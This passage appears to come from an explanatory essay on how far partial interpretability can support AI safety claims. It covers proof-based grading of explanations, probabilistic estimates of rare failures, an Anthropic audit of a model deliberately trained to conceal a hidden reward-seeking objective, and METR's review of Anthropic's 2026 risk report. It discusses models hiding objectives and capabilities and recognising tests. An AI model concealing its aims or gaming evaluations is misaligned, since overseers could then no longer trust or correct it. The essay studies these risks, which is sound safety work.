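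Researchers can shorten the proof further because small numbers receive little attention. They group all numbers far enough below the largest one and assume that the network copies from whichever one in the group would make its output worst. This requires fewer checks, but the proof counts some inputs the network gets right as errors.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
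|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers, with careful treatment of averages | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the careful treatment of averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it does not rule out nearly 800,000 wrong answers, while the networks make about 13,000 on average.

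The last two rows differ because worst-case reasoning often underestimates a total when it treats each part separately. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 in one situation and 10 and 0 in another. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a worst case of 0. Gross and colleagues partly avoided this problem by first moving the predictable average of one part into the other, so that they had to assume the worst only about what was left.

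They also measured how much each proof left unexplained, by counting the numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. The proof that runs the network on every input leaves about a billion numbers, one for each of the 64 scores on each input. The second proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones about 8,000. Across the 102 kinds of proof they tried, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. Proofs that described the attention pattern by a single trend gave better guarantees for networks that followed the trend more closely.

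Grading an explanation by the proof it produces is stricter than testing it by giving the unexplained parts average values or values from other inputs, because a proof has to assume the worst values those parts could take. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging any explanation of how a network's parts cause its behaviour, since an inaccurate explanation produces a weak guarantee and a needlessly complicated one produces a long proof.

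The experiment partly answers Gao's reader. It shows that researchers can prove something about every input without explaining everything. The researchers also didn't have to start again for each network, because they interpreted one in detail and then used the same kinds of proof on all 151. But the parts of the proofs they couldn't shorten seemed to cover the parts of the network they didn't understand. For example, they knew that the head copied numbers but not how its weights did so, so a computer had to work through those weights in full.

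### Why small errors add up

The biggest obstacle was that small unexplained effects can combine. The network's attention pattern comes from multiplying several grids of weights. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each grid with a simpler one. Each replacement was nearly right, but they didn't know how the small errors would interact, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors all reinforced each other. The resulting upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

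Deeper networks could make this much worse. If an error of 0.001 might double at every layer, a proof would have to allow for an error of more than 1,000 after 20 layers. In a real network the errors might mostly cancel out, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow. That would support Gao's reader, because researchers who left out the detail they hoped to avoid would be uncertain about how the errors combine.

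A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, such as "the network names the largest number in at least 95% of cases." Nobody has an equally precise definition of deception that covers everything a language model might do. Even with such a definition, average accuracy would be the wrong thing to guarantee if a single rare failure could be disastrous, because an average doesn't show which inputs might go wrong or how badly.

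### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might give up worst-case proofs and look for arguments about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has been developing this idea. Its starting point is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out in 2022. Someone estimating a quantity assumes that its parts are unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise, then revises the estimate.

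Suppose a model takes a dangerous action only if two internal signals are active at once, and each is active on one input in 1,000. If researchers know nothing else, they can prove only that the action occurs on at most one input in 1,000, because the signals might always appear together. If they assume the signals are independent, they would estimate one in a million. If they find that both signals respond to the same phrase, they should raise that estimate, possibly to one in 1,000.

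Such an estimate could be useful where ordinary testing fails. If the real rate is one in a million, a test on 100,000 random inputs will probably find no cases. Someone who had studied the mechanism could still estimate how often the action would occur and identify what change in circumstances would make it more common.

The method's weakness is that overlooking a connection affects the estimate in the same way as there being no connection. If a model has a hidden aim that researchers have failed to find, that aim might be what connects the signals. To trust a low estimate, researchers would need some evidence that no important connections remain undiscovered, which is another claim of absence. This claim may be easier to support than a proof, but it still requires a fairly thorough search of the network.

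ARC has so far produced results only for very small networks, and it could not derive the accuracy of even its 432-weight network from the network's parts. Estimates like these are therefore far from supporting a safety claim about a large language model.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Partial understanding has been more useful for finding problems that researchers planted. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective.

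| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and its training data | Found the objective |
| One | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective. None of them explained more than a small part of the model. The audit is therefore good evidence that people can find a hidden objective without a complete account of the model.

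It is less clear how much interpretability contributed, because the same teams could also search the training data, where documents about the supposed flaws of reward models gave them an important clue. An objective that arose by accident might not come with such documents. The later experiment, in which AI agents investigated a model with the same kind of objective, is more informative here because agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded without the training data.

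The audit also gives little basis for interpreting a clean result. The model did have a hidden objective, and one team missed it. Four investigations of one model can't establish how often an audit would miss a hidden objective, let alone one that nobody had planted. To estimate that, researchers would need many models, some with different hidden objectives and some with none, and auditors who didn't know which were which.

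### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic had to make a claim of absence about its own models. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
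- Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment makes it unlikely.

None of these claims depends on explaining a whole model. Several moderately good reasons can support a confident conclusion, but only if a single error would not undermine them all. If earlier models had also hidden their aims successfully, for example, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading for the same reason as its assessment of the new ones. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that they have stronger hidden capabilities.

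The report rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the previous rating was "very low". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

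METR had already raised that last criticism, about how often the checks would miss a problem, in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) doubted how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have known it was being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about the whole industry. AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

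Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their findings are good evidence that Anthropic's argument was too weak to rule out misalignment, but they are not evidence that the models were misaligned or that only a complete account could have made the argument strong enough. Better evidence about how often the checks miss hidden aims would also have strengthened it.

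The review also shows that a developer can sometimes defend a release without ruling out misalignment, by arguing that the model can't do catastrophic harm whatever its aims. This argument doesn't require an explanation of the model's mechanisms, but it does require evidence that the model isn't hiding what it can do. It also weakens as models become more capable, so developers who rely on it now will eventually need something else.

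### Matching the claim to the understanding

Different amounts of understanding support different safety claims, as long as the people making those claims state their limits.

| What people have | What they can reasonably claim | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism that they have tested by intervention | The model contains it, and it affects behaviour in the tested cases | Something else in the model may have the same effect |
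| A tested explanation of one behaviour | The model will probably behave this way on similar inputs | An unusual input may involve other parts |
| Clean results from checks with known success rates | A problem of the kinds that the checks can find is unlikely | The model may have a problem of another kind, or recognise the checks |
| A partial explanation and an estimate for the rest | A failure is probably rarer than a certain rate | Researchers may have missed a connection |
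| A partial explanation and a proof about the rest | Failures cannot exceed a certain rate on a defined set of inputs | The model may meet inputs outside that set, or the rate may be too high to be useful |
| A complete account | The model contains no mechanism that fits a given description | The description may leave out something dangerous |

Weaker claims are often enough. A developer who finds a mechanism that causes harm can delay a release without understanding the rest of the model. Someone who uses a model to sort photographs may be satisfied with a failure rate from ordinary tests. A developer who wants to give a very capable model control over important systems needs the much stronger claim that the model contains no harmful mechanism, and nobody currently has the evidence to support it.

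Even a complete account would not settle every question about safety. People would still have to decide which mechanisms to look for, and a computation that is harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another. For example, a model could use its predictions of what people believe to explain something clearly or to deceive them. Researchers who knew exactly how the model makes these predictions might still not know what it will use them for, because that may depend on instructions and tools it receives after release.
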